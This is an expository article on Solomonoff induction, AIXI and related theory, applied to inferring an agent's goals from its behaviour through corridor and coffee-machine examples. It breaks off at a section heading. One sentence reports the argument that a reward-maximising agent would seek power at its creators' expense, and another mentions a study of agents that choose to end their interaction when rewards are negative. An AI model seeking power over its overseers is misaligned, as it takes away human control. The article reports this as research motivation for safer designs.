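# Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the Speed Prior as foundations for inferring agents' preferences from behaviour

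## The question of reading goals from actions, and the terms it needs

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff first described in 1960. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far and gives shorter programs more weight. AIXI is a theoretical agent that chooses its actions using such predictions, and the Speed Prior is a related way of weighting programs that also penalises long running times. All three concern prediction and action in general, but behaviour is also data, and several researchers have asked whether the same preference for short explanations could help an observer infer what an agent wants from what it does.

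Suppose a corridor has five rooms in a row, with coffee in the fifth. An observer has watched one person there long enough to know what the person does in every room. The person goes right, towards the coffee, in rooms 1, 2 and 4, goes left in room 3, and stays put in room 5. Starting from room 1, the person therefore walks to room 3 and then paces between rooms 2 and 3 forever. The person reaches the coffee from another room only by starting in room 4.

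The person may want coffee and make a mistake in room 3, or may want to pace. The person may also want to avoid the coffee, in which case the turn in room 3 is sensible and the mistake happens in room 4. Someone trying to help would act quite differently in each case, and no further observation in this corridor would show which explanation is right.

### Agents, policies and planners

The person is an *agent*, meaning anything that picks actions in response to its situation. The corridor is the *environment*, which consists of a set of situations, or states (the five rooms), the actions open to the agent (left and right), and a rule for what each action leads to. The rule can involve chance, as with a door that sticks one time in ten. A *policy*, written π, gives the agent's action in every state. The person's policy for the first four rooms is RRLR (right, right, left, right), one of sixteen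 possible policies.

Two kinds of function can represent what an agent wants. A *reward function*, R, scores single steps, for instance by giving one point for each moment the person is in the coffee room. A *utility function*, U, scores whole histories, for instance by giving one point if the person has visited every room by noon. Fixed scores for each room could not express this second goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, connect an agent's goal to its behaviour with a *planner*, a procedure that takes in a reward function and outputs a policy. The planner includes whatever rationality or bias the agent has. Given a reward for coffee alone, a perfect planner outputs RRRR, while a planner that is perfect except for a wrong turn in room 3 outputs RRLR. A hypothesis about the person therefore has two parts,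 a planner p and a reward function R, and it fits the behaviour when p(R) = π.

### Priors and the length of descriptions

A *prior* is the probability an observer gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule calculates the posteriors by multiplying each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the observer starts with 80 per cent on coffee and 20 per cent on pacing, and that a coffee-seeker in room 3 turns left by mistake one time in ten, while a pacer there turns left nine times in ten. After one left turn the products are 0.08 and 0.18, so pacing now has a posterior of about 69 per cent. The observer supplied both the priors and the probabilities of turning left, so the only input from the person's behaviour was the turn itself.

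One way to choose priors less arbitrarily is to base them on the length of each hypothesis's description, which requires a standard way to measure length. A *universal machine* is a computer that can run any program written for any other computer, given a suitable translator. An ordinary laptop would qualify if it had unlimited memory. With one universal machine chosen as the reference machine, the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on that machine and stops.

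A million alternating zeros and ones have a low K, because a short loop prints them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a million, because there are too few short programs to print most strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The same holds for policies. In a corridor of a thousand rooms, "go right everywhere" takes a very short program, and "go right except in room 3" takes a few more bits to name the exception. A policy with a coin-toss direction in each room takes about a thousand bits. No program can calculate K for every string, because some shorter program may still be running and no general method can tell whether it will stop and print x.

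Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed constant. Let A and B be two universal machines, and let c be the length in bits of a translator that lets A run B's programs. Putting the translator in front of the shortest program that prints x on B gives a program that prints x on A, so K on machine A is at most K on machine B plus c. A translator in the other direction gives the matching bound. Neither translator depends on x, so the same constant holds for every string. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the machines, which matters little for very long strings but a great deal for one as short as RRLR.

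### From revealed preference to inverse reinforcement learning

Economists tried to read goals from actions well before computer scientists did. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on purchases alone, with no appeal to feelings of satisfaction. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for the first basket. The shopper should then not buy the second basket at other prices when the first is affordable. If a shopper's choices are consistent in this way, including across chains of comparisons, an economist can construct a utility function that accounts for all of them. This theory, called *revealed preference*, treats every purchase as what the shopper wanted and makes no allowance for mistakes.

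Later economists extended the idea to sequences of choices. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey that work and its counterpart in machine learning. They find that the two fields started independently but ended up with very similar mathematics.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a policy and looks for the reward function, reversing reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and he and Andrew Ng gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to Rawat and Rust, Russell and Ng had two uses in mind: modelling how humans and animals learn, and obtaining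 a reward function from which to build an agent that does well at some task.

In the basic version the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, and assumes that the policy is the best possible one for the unknown reward. Ng and Russell found the exact condition a reward function must meet. Write R as a list of the rewards for being in each state, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount factor, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and P_a the same table for an agent that always takes action a. With I as the identity matrix, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

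(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward from each state if the agent follows its policy. So the condition means that the agent would not gain in any state by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy.

In the corridor, this allows a fourth reading, in which the person is perfectly rational and RRLR contains no mistakes. Suppose γ is 0.9, each moment in room 2 or room 3 is worth 1, each moment with the coffee is worth 1.05, and moments in rooms 1 and 4 are worth nothing. Pacing between rooms 2 and 3 forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and staying with the coffee forever is worth 10.5. From room 3, the person must pass through room 4 to reach the coffee, and that one-step delay reduces 10.5 to 9.45. This is less than 10, so the person turns back. From room 4, the coffee is next door, so going right is worth 10.5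 and turning back is worth 10, and the person goes right.

An agent for whom the coffee is worth 1.02, 1.10, or anything else between 1 and about 1.11 does the same. So does an agent who gets nothing from any room, since every policy is equally good for it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this abundance of solutions degeneracy, and handles it with rules of thumb that favour rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Such a rule picks out one reward function but gives no evidence that the agent has it.

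### What remains open for a rational agent

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort these surplus solutions by whether they matter. Some differ only in how they write the reward down. Double every reward in the corridor, or add 3 to each, and the agent behaves exactly as before, in this environment and in every other one. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same wants as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, just as a price in cents is the same price in dollars. The observer can set the worst state to 0 and the best to 1 and lose nothing. (The reward of zero everywhere also survives any amount of evidence, but an agent that really had it would have no wants to get wrong.)

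The other surplus solutions are different preferences that happen to produce the same behaviour in the observed environment. Amin and Singh give the example of a walled grid in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may have a reward, or a square y on the way may also have a smaller one. When the walls are moved, the agent's behaviour shows that it also values y, and prefers y to x when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four.

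They also prove how much an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will could learn this way. The experimenter first lets the agent choose between pairs of states, to find its best and its worst. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there for good and a lottery over the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. In the corridor, the experimenter could offer the person a choice between room 3 for good and a lottery with a 93 per cent chance of the coffee room for good and a 7 per cent chance of an empty one. The person takes the lottery if coffee is worth 1.10, because it then averages 1.02 a step, but stays in room 3 if coffee is worth 1.02, because the lottery then averages only 0.95.

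Observing the agent in new environments resolves this ambiguity, but watching it longer in the same corridor would add nothing. Rawat and Rust show why with a general method for constructing rewards that behaviour in a single environment cannot distinguish. The method assigns any number h to each state, then adds to the reward for every step γ times the h of the state the agent enters, minus the h of the state it leaves. Over a whole history the additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on where the agent started, so the ranking of its options stays the same. If the actions come to have different results, an agent with the altered reward may act differently from one with the original. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that, for agents whose choices contain a certain kind of randomness, behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines the reward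 up to a constant.

As Amin and Singh concede, an experimenter can rarely create any environment they want and must choose well among those available. The assumption that the agent acts optimally is a larger worry. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes it a little. The agent in that paper is still finding out what it likes, as a film viewer might try several genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer knows only that the agent's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, the observer can work out which action is best but has no guarantee of learning by how much. Unlike this agent, which eventually gets things right, one that keeps erring in unknown ways creates a further ambiguity, which new environments may not remove.

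### Why an observer would want the goal

RRLR correctly predicts every step the person in this corridor takes, so an observer who only wanted to predict could stop there. One reason to infer the person's goal as well is to help them. A helper who copied the policy would just pace alongside the person, but one who knew that the person wants coffee could point out the turn in room 3 and help them reach it from room 1, which their own behaviour never does. The same advice would be a nuisance if the person were pacing for exercise.

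The other reason is that policies carry over poorly to new situations. RRLR doesn't specify what to do in a corridor of nine rooms, or in one with the coffee in room 1, whereas a goal applies to both. Economists rely on this property of goals. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long, and with so little variation, that past sales cannot show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to calculate behaviour under others. It concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Nobody has observed Denmark under those taxes, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the estimated preferences.

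Knowing an agent's goals is not always enough to predict what it will do in a new setting, because agents also act on beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that picks treatments to produce a known outcome and correctly predicts the effect of each one on its present patients. The AI could hold either of two beliefs about cause and effect that fit everything it has done so far but would lead it to choose opposite treatments once the patients take a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Likewise, someone in the corridor who turns left in room 3 may simply believe that the coffee is in room 2.

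So the observer has to choose among explanations that fit the data equally well, and any rule for choosing brings in a preference from outside the data. Sometimes that preference is hidden. For example, Rawat and Rust report that the wide-margin rule of Ng and Russell is equivalent to Bayes' rule with a particular prior, one that favours rewards that are zero in most places. Solomonoff's theory offers an arguably more general prior, the *universal prior*, which covers every hypothesis a computer can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Can this prior distinguish the person who wants coffee from the person who wants to pace when the actions fit both?

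## Solomonoff induction and the weighting of hypotheses by program length

The task in Solomonoff's theory is to predict the next symbol of a string from the symbols so far. The string can record anything, including a person's actions. Starting from room 1, the person in the corridor produces the string RRLRLRL….

The hypotheses are programs for the reference machine. For this purpose the machine reads its program one bit at a time and prints symbols that it cannot later erase. A program may stop, or it may go on printing forever. The universal prior gives a string x the weight

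M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|,

where |p| is the length of program p in bits and the sum covers every program whose output begins with x. To avoid counting a program again each time someone adds useless bits to its end, the sum includes only programs that would no longer print x if they lost their last bit.

M(x) is also a probability, which is how Marcus Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, introduce it. Suppose each bit the machine reads comes from a fair coin flip. The flips spell out program p with probability 2^−|p|, so M(x) is the chance that the machine prints something beginning with x. Random programs produce orderly output far more often than random typing does. If each flip determined a symbol directly, the chance of getting a million alternating Rs and Ls would be 2^−1,000,000. But a short program can print the same sequence with a loop, and if that program takes 30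 bits, the flips produce the sequence with probability at least 2^−30, or about one in a billion.

To predict, divide the weight of the string with a symbol b added by the weight of the string so far:

M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x).

Bayes' rule is especially easy to apply in Solomonoff induction because each program either prints the observed string or does not, and so gives the observation a probability of one or zero. Updating means discarding the programs that got a symbol wrong and rescaling the weights of the others.

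### A case with three programs

Suppose only three programs exist, and the person has so far taken two steps right. All three programs print RR, so none has been ruled out.

| Program | Length | Output | Weight | Share after RR | Share after RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | RRRRRR… | 8/64 | 73% | 0 |
| B | 5 bits | RRLRLR… | 2/64 | 18% | 67% |
| C | 6 bits | RRLRRL… | 1/64 | 9% | 33% |

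M(RR) is 11/64. Only A continues with R, so M(RRR) is 8/64 and the probability of another step right is 8/11, or 73 per cent. The person turns left, which refutes A and leaves B with twice the weight of C, because B is one bit shorter. B and C both continue with R at the fourth step but differ at the fifth, where the probability of left is 67 per cent. The person goes left at the fifth step, which leaves only B.

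M(xR) and M(xL) can add up to less than M(x), which could not happen with an ordinary probability distribution. For example, a fourth program, D, that is 6 bits long, prints RR and then runs forever without printing anything else would raise M(RR) to 12/64 without adding to M(RRR) or M(RRL). The prediction after RR would then be 67 per cent for R and 25 per cent for L, with the other 8 per cent going to no symbol. A function that can lose probability in this way is called a *semimeasure*.

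No algorithm can remove all the programs like D, for the same reason that none can compute K for every string. Some writers interpret the lost probability as the chance that the sequence ends, or even that the universe does. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) objects that a string could record such an ending with symbols, like any other event, and treats semimeasures as mainly a technical necessity.

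### Sources that involve chance

The person might turn left in room 3 only nine times in ten. M covers this kind of behaviour too, because a program can begin with a description of a random source and use the bits after it as the source's coin flips. Adding up the weights over all possible flips gives back the source's own probabilities. This leads to a second way of writing M, which matches the first up to a constant factor:

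M(x) ≈ Σ 2^−K(ν) ν(x).

Here ν stands for a possible source, ν(x) is the probability that it produces a string beginning with x, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes ν. The sum covers every computable distribution, along with the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. In this form M is a weighted average of the predictions of all these sources, with more weight on simpler ones. Sterkenburg presents a theorem showing that the two forms are exactly equal for suitable weights.

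### The convergence theorem

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that M's predictions approach those of the true source, whichever computable source that is. Let μ be the true source, and let S_t be the expected squared difference between the probability M gives to R at step t and the probability μ gives it. Then

S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2,

up to a constant that depends on the reference machine. Since ½ ln 2 is about 0.35, a source with a 100-bit description allows a total of about 35 over infinitely many predictions. Each time M's probability is off by more than 0.1, it adds more than 0.01 to the total, so on average this can happen at most about 3,500 times. Hutter notes that the theorem does not show when these errors occur. It also does not require the source to be stable or the observations to be independent of one another.

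The proof rests on a property called *dominance*:

M(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) μ(x) for every string x, again up to a constant.

To see why it holds, take the shortest description of μ, which is K(μ) bits long. Putting this description in front of any sequence of coin flips that leads μ to produce x gives a program for x. Each of these programs is K(μ) bits longer than its flips, so their total weight is 2^−K(μ) times μ(x). M(x) includes this weight and possibly that of other programs.

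Dominance means that the ratio μ(x)/M(x) never exceeds 2^K(μ), however long x becomes, so its natural logarithm never exceeds K(μ) ln 2. Because μ(x) and M(x) are both products of one-step predictions, this logarithm is a sum with one term for each step. The average of each term over what μ might produce is the *relative entropy* between the two predictions, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With two symbols, the relative entropy is at least twice the squared difference between the predictions. Twice the sum of the S_t is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2, which is the theorem.

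Most of the error that the bound allows may occur early in the sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes a sequence that repeats one image with a complexity of a million bits. The bound on the total error is enormous, but nearly all of the error occurs during the first copy, because after that a very short program can reproduce the image from what has already appeared.

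Dominance also helps when no computable source produced the data, which may be true of human behaviour. Suppose we penalise a predictor at each step by the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. On any string, M's total penalty exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's description plus a constant. So if some program can predict a person well, M can too.

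### Why no program can calculate M

A program can approximate M(x) from below. It runs the first possible program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps, and so on, and whenever one of them prints x, it adds that program's weight to a running total. The total never falls and gets as close to M(x) as anyone likes. But there is no way to know how close it is at any moment, because a program that has been running for a billion years may still print x. (M gives such a program the same weight as a fast one of equal length, which the Speed Prior does not.)

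The predictions are harder to approximate than M itself because each is a ratio of two totals that are both still rising, so the estimate can go up or down. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) that no program can approximate M's predictions from below. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. If a program could do so, another program could use its estimates to print Rs until the estimated probability of another R passed one half, then print an L, and repeat. The resulting string would be computable, yet M would assign a probability below one half to infinitely many of its symbols, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

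Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that any computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Such a sequence can be constructed by calculating the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing a symbol to which it gives at most one half. The predictor never learns to predict this sequence, although a program that ran the same calculation would predict it perfectly. Any predictor that works on all computable sequences must therefore be incomputable, and every practical approximation of M, such as one that cuts programs off after a fixed time, loses this guarantee.

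*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers predictors that are close to the universal predictor M on average, as a trained neural network might be. It proves that the total error of such a predictor on a particular source μ can grow in proportion to 2^K(μ), doubling with each extra bit of the source's complexity K(μ). The total error of the exact M grows only with K(μ).

Computers have recently checked much of the mathematics that K rests on. Alexey Milovanov (2026), in *Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity*, announced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. They show that changing the reference machine changes K by at most a constant, that some strings cannot be shortened by any program, and that no program calculates K. Milovanov's library, *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, now contains essentially all of a standard textbook by Shen,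 Uspensky and Vereshchagin. Other researchers have begun to build on the library, using it in *Complete bipartite embeddings, lattice non-embeddability, and non-Euclidean powers of information distance* (2026) to verify new theorems about how far apart two strings are in information.

### Why shorter programs should count for more

Rathmanner and Hutter trace the weighting to Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, and to the Greek philosopher Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits. M combines them by giving every program some weight and halving the weight with each extra bit. Hutter shows the benefit of keeping every explanation by comparing M with a method that predicts from the single best hypothesis. That method's bound on total squared error grows with 2^K(μ). For a source with a 10-bit description, the bound is in the thousands,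 while M's is in single digits.

Rathmanner and Hutter also derive the preference for short programs from indifference. They give equal weight to all programs of some large length ℓ. A 10-bit program appears among these 2^(ℓ−10) times, once for each way of filling the remaining bits, while a 20-bit program appears only 2^(ℓ−20) times. The shorter program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight, exactly as in M.

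A more formal argument comes from Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, who show that four demands on a predictor's behaviour lead to Solomonoff induction:

- *Computability*: the predictor must give its prediction as a program, so programs are the hypotheses.
- *Rationality*: it must accept and refuse bets consistently. For instance, if it accepts two bets separately, it must accept them together. A predictor that does this acts as if it had assigned a probability to each program.
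- *Indifference*: its first choice between programs may depend only on their lengths and on the stakes, which yields the weights 2^−|p|.
- *Time consistency*: it must not change its choice when a new symbol agrees with what it chose, which yields Bayes' rule.

The preference for short programs comes from the third demand, and an example from Sunehag and Hutter shows how much it depends on the choice of code. A box holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the first bit of the code separates fruit from vegetables and a second bit separates apples from oranges, indifference about each bit gives the carrot a probability of one half. If each item has its own letter instead, the carrot's probability is one third. Sunehag and Hutter take the code from a universal machine, but this leaves open which universal machine to use.

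These arguments assume that program length is the right thing to count, and do not prove that the world favours short programs. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity even explains M's success. The convergence theorem depends on dominance, and any weighted average of the same sources has that property if every source has some weight. For a source with weight w, the bound contains −log w where M's has K(μ). The predictions would still converge if the weights came from a computable rule unrelated to simplicity. Sterkenburg also points out that a biased coin yields the same family of universal priors as a fair one, even though a program's weight under the biased coin depends on which bits it contains as well as on how many.

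One reply is that nobody can avoid favouring short programs to some extent. There are infinitely many programs and their weights cannot add up to more than one, so for any small amount, there is a length beyond which all longer programs together have less weight than that. According to Hutter, no other prior that a program can approximate from below gives better error bounds than M's, apart from constants. Rathmanner and Hutter add that the world does seem full of simple patterns, and mention how well image compressors that look for repeated structure work on photographs of nature. This is decent evidence that simplicity has been a good guide so far, but expecting it to remain one is itself an induction, so using that expectation to justify the prior would be circular.

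For prediction, the dispute affects how fast a predictor learns more than whether it learns, since enough data will outweigh any prior that gives the true source some weight. But when two explanations always make the same predictions, data cannot change their relative weight, which depends only on the prior. The convergence theorem does not imply that the prior favours the correct one.

### What M learns in the corridor

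Suppose M is given the person's full record from room 1, RRLRLRL…, and the shortest program for it takes 12 bits. The record has no randomness, so a simpler bound applies. If we take 1 minus the probability M gives to the actual next step, and add this up over the whole infinite record, the total is at most 12 ln 2, or about 8.3. M therefore soon gives each actual step a probability close to 1. The probability it gives to a break in the pattern after n steps shrinks roughly as 2^−K(n). Oddly, this makes a break slightly more probable after 1,000,000 steps than after 982,093, because the round number has a shorter description.

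The 12-bit program prints R and then repeats RL. It does not represent rooms, coffee or wants. M outputs only a probability for the next step, which is enough to imitate the person but does not specify their goal. If the record also listed the room at each step and included walks from every starting point, M would learn the whole policy, RRLR to the coffee and staying put there, but its output would still not include a goal.

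Some of the longer programs in the sum involve goals. One might work out the way to the coffee and add a wrong turn in room 3, while another might simulate a person who enjoys pacing. Suppose the first takes 40 bits and the second 38. The pacing program then has four times the weight of the coffee program before the person takes a step. Both print the same record, so the ratio is still four to one after a million steps, and the 12-bit loop outweighs the two of them together by more than fifty million to one. When M is written as an average over sources, the person who wants coffee and the person who wants to pace count as a single source, and so as one hypothesis, because they give every record the same probability.

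## AIXI, the ideal agent built on Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's M predicts what comes next but doesn't choose actions. To infer what a person wants from their behaviour, an observer also needs an account of how wants lead to actions. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is such an account for an ideal agent. It weights programs as M does and follows the standard rule of rational choice, taking the action with the highest expected payoff.

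### Actions, observations and rewards

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action a_k, and the environment returns an observation o_k and a numerical reward r_k. In the corridor, the observation could be the room number, and the reward could be 1 in the coffee room and 0 elsewhere. Rewards can also be rare. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a chess player that receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

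The agent always tries to maximise its total reward, but how it must act to do so depends on what the environment rewards. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Hutter, compares this to training an animal, which may only want treats but will learn many different tricks to get them.

AIXI does not know which environment it is in. Its hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's actions and output observations and rewards, and each program q has the weight 2^−|q|. For an agent that lives for m cycles, the action in cycle k is

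a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_q 2^−|q|,

where the last sum covers every program q that outputs exactly the observations and rewards o_1r_1 … o_mr_m when it receives the actions a_1 … a_m. The rule is easiest to read from right to left:

- *The weight, Σ_q 2^−|q|*, measures how plausible one complete sequence of observations and rewards is, given the actions. Programs that contradict what the agent has already seen drop out of the sum, which is how AIXI learns.
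- *The total, r_k + … + r_m*, is the reward that this sequence would bring from now until the end of the agent's life.
- *The sums* average over the environment's possible responses, and *the maxima* pick the agent's best action. They alternate because the agent sees each response before it chooses again. A chess program searches in a similar way, except that it assumes the opponent's best reply instead of averaging over replies.
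- *The argmax* selects the action for which all of this comes out highest.

No program can carry out this calculation exactly, since it relies on the same kind of sum as Solomonoff's prior. "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation", co-written by M. Hutter, describes an approximation that learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules.

### A choice between two coffee machines

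Suppose an agent lives for one cycle and can use either an instant-coffee machine or an espresso machine. Only two programs are possible, and in both, instant coffee gives a reward of 0.5. In a 3-bit program the espresso machine is broken and gives 0, while in a 5-bit program it works and gives 1. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalise to 0.8 and 0.2. Espresso therefore has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so AIXI chooses instant coffee. It receives 0.5, as both programs predicted, so the normalised weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2.

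With a longer life, the agent has a reason to try the espresso machine. A reward of 0 would rule out the 5-bit program, and the agent would drink instant coffee from then on. A reward of 1 would rule out the 3-bit program, and the agent would stay with espresso. Over ten cycles, this plan has an expected total reward of 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.6, compared with 5 for ten cups of instant coffee. The two plans have equal expected reward at four cycles. AIXI thus explores without being instructed to, but only when it expects the information to increase its total reward.

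An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so one that never tries the espresso machine can go on believing that the machine is broken. In prediction, a wrong belief eventually leads to visible errors, because the predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted.

### What AIXI guarantees

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that other agents may collect more reward than AIXI in a particular environment, but none has a higher expected reward across environments weighted by the universal prior. AIXI is optimal in this sense by definition, so the result is only as persuasive as the prior.

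Hutter proved two further properties in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002). The first is *Pareto optimality*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI maximises the weighted average of expected rewards across environments, and every environment has a positive weight. A policy that did better in one environment and no worse in the others would therefore have a higher average than AIXI, which is impossible.

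The other property concerns the long run. A policy is *self-optimising* for a class of environments if, in each of them, its average reward approaches what an agent that knew the environment would get. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimising for a class, so is an agent that follows AIXI's rule but considers only environments in that class. If a policy's shortfall from the informed agent shrinks to zero in every environment, so does its weighted average shortfall across them. The AIXI-like agent has the highest weighted average reward, so its weighted average shortfall is no larger. Because every weight is positive, its shortfall must also shrink to zero in each environment. Suitable classes include gambling on slot machines with unknown odds, and environments with a fixed set of states in which the agent can always return to where it was.

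No agent can achieve this in every computable environment. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes two environments in which the first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other. An agent that does not know which environment it is in has no basis for choosing, and whatever it chooses leads to hell in one of them.

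Hutter also shows that the small error bounds of Solomonoff induction do not carry over to action. If a lock has 1,024 possible codes, about 10 bits are enough to describe the right one, but an agent has to try the codes one at a time. Whatever order it chooses, the right code may come last, after 1,023 failures. The number of mistakes can therefore grow with 2^K(μ), whereas M's error grows with K(μ).

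Pareto optimality is also a weak guarantee. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy has this property when the class contains all computable environments. Wherever two policies differ, some environment rewards the choice of one and punishes the choice of the other, so neither matches or beats the other in every environment. They also cite Laurent Orseau's proof that AIXI fails to act optimally in some computable environments, even in the long run. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. The main remaining claim for AIXI is that it is optimal by construction, which can be worth very little if the reference machine is badly chosen.

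### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned AIXI's objective into a score for any agent. The *universal intelligence* of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ),

where μ ranges over computable environments and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. To keep the sum finite, they include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, and no program can calculate the score exactly.

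A specialist scores badly because it does well in few environments. The chess computer Deep Blue did extremely well in one, but that environment is fairly complex and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing in the rest. *Universal Intelligence* ranks it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one.

The measure rewards good bets, which sometimes turn out badly. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to twenty ten-dollar notes one at a time, asks "Yes or No?", and hands over the note after each yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will say yes, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that note. An observer who inferred goals from results would wrongly conclude that the player wanted to die.

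Each environment in the sum comes with its own rewards, and so with its own goal. A high score shows that an agent is good at pursuing goals in general but gives no information about which goal it has. (An alternative measure by Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, scores an agent against one given goal.)

### Goals other than reward

A person in a corridor receives no reward signal that an observer could see. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to agents that care about something other than a reward signal, by replacing the total reward in AIXI's rule with a utility function U over whole histories. Part of their motive is safety, since an agent that maximises a reward signal would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever they rewarded it for.

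The utility function has to be continuous, which means that the first n steps of a history determine its utility more and more closely as n grows. Otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and gets a utility of 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. It always does better by waiting one more step, but if it waits forever it gets nothing.

Anyone who defines such a utility function must also decide how to handle lost probability. Some programs eventually stop producing observations, just as some programs in M stop printing symbols. The usual interpretation is that the agent has died, in which case histories that end need utilities too. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with a "perilous" environment, where a safe action always brings a reward of 1 and a risky one brings 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the risky action's reward arrives.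 Rewards are weighted by ½ at step 1, ¼ at step 2, and so on. Always playing safe is then worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth ⅔.

When an agent can die, the zero point of the reward scale matters. Adding a constant to every reward did not change the behaviour of the person in the corridor. But if we subtract 3 from every reward in the perilous environment, taking the risk is worth more than playing safe (−⅓ versus −2), because dying ends the losses. In 2016, Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied such suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards.

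Wyeth and Hutter propose to treat lost probability as ignorance instead. The agent does not know how the history continues, and it rates each policy by the worst possible continuation. When rewards are never negative and can be zero, this gives the same values as death with no further reward. In the perilous environment the values differ, because even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Taking the risk then has a value of 4/3, which is higher than the value of playing safe. So two agents with the same rewards and the same prior can act differently if they interpret lost probability differently. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that lost probability matches a real risk of death. They also concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

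### A universal agent without a model of the world

AIXI plans by running programs that represent the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, February 2026) presented AIQI, the first universal agent that doesn't use such programs. AIQI applies the same kind of induction directly to its own future rewards. For each available action, it predicts the total discounted reward over a fixed number of steps, based on the rewards that followed its past actions. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, except for a small fraction of the time, when it acts at random.

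Kim and Lee proved that AIQI can be set to come eventually as close to optimal behaviour as one likes in every environment of a class. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true pattern of its own rewards. AIXI lacks this guarantee, as does every agent that never acts at random. However, AIQI is not self-optimising in the sense of Hutter's theorem, which also covers agents that learn from a history produced by someone else's policy. From such a history, AIQI may learn to choose the actions that worked best for the other agent, who might have followed them up differently than AIQI would.

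An observer with full access to AIQI's workings would still have trouble recovering its beliefs about the world separately from its goal. Its predictions of reward already mix facts about the environment with facts about what the environment rewards.

### Running the map backwards

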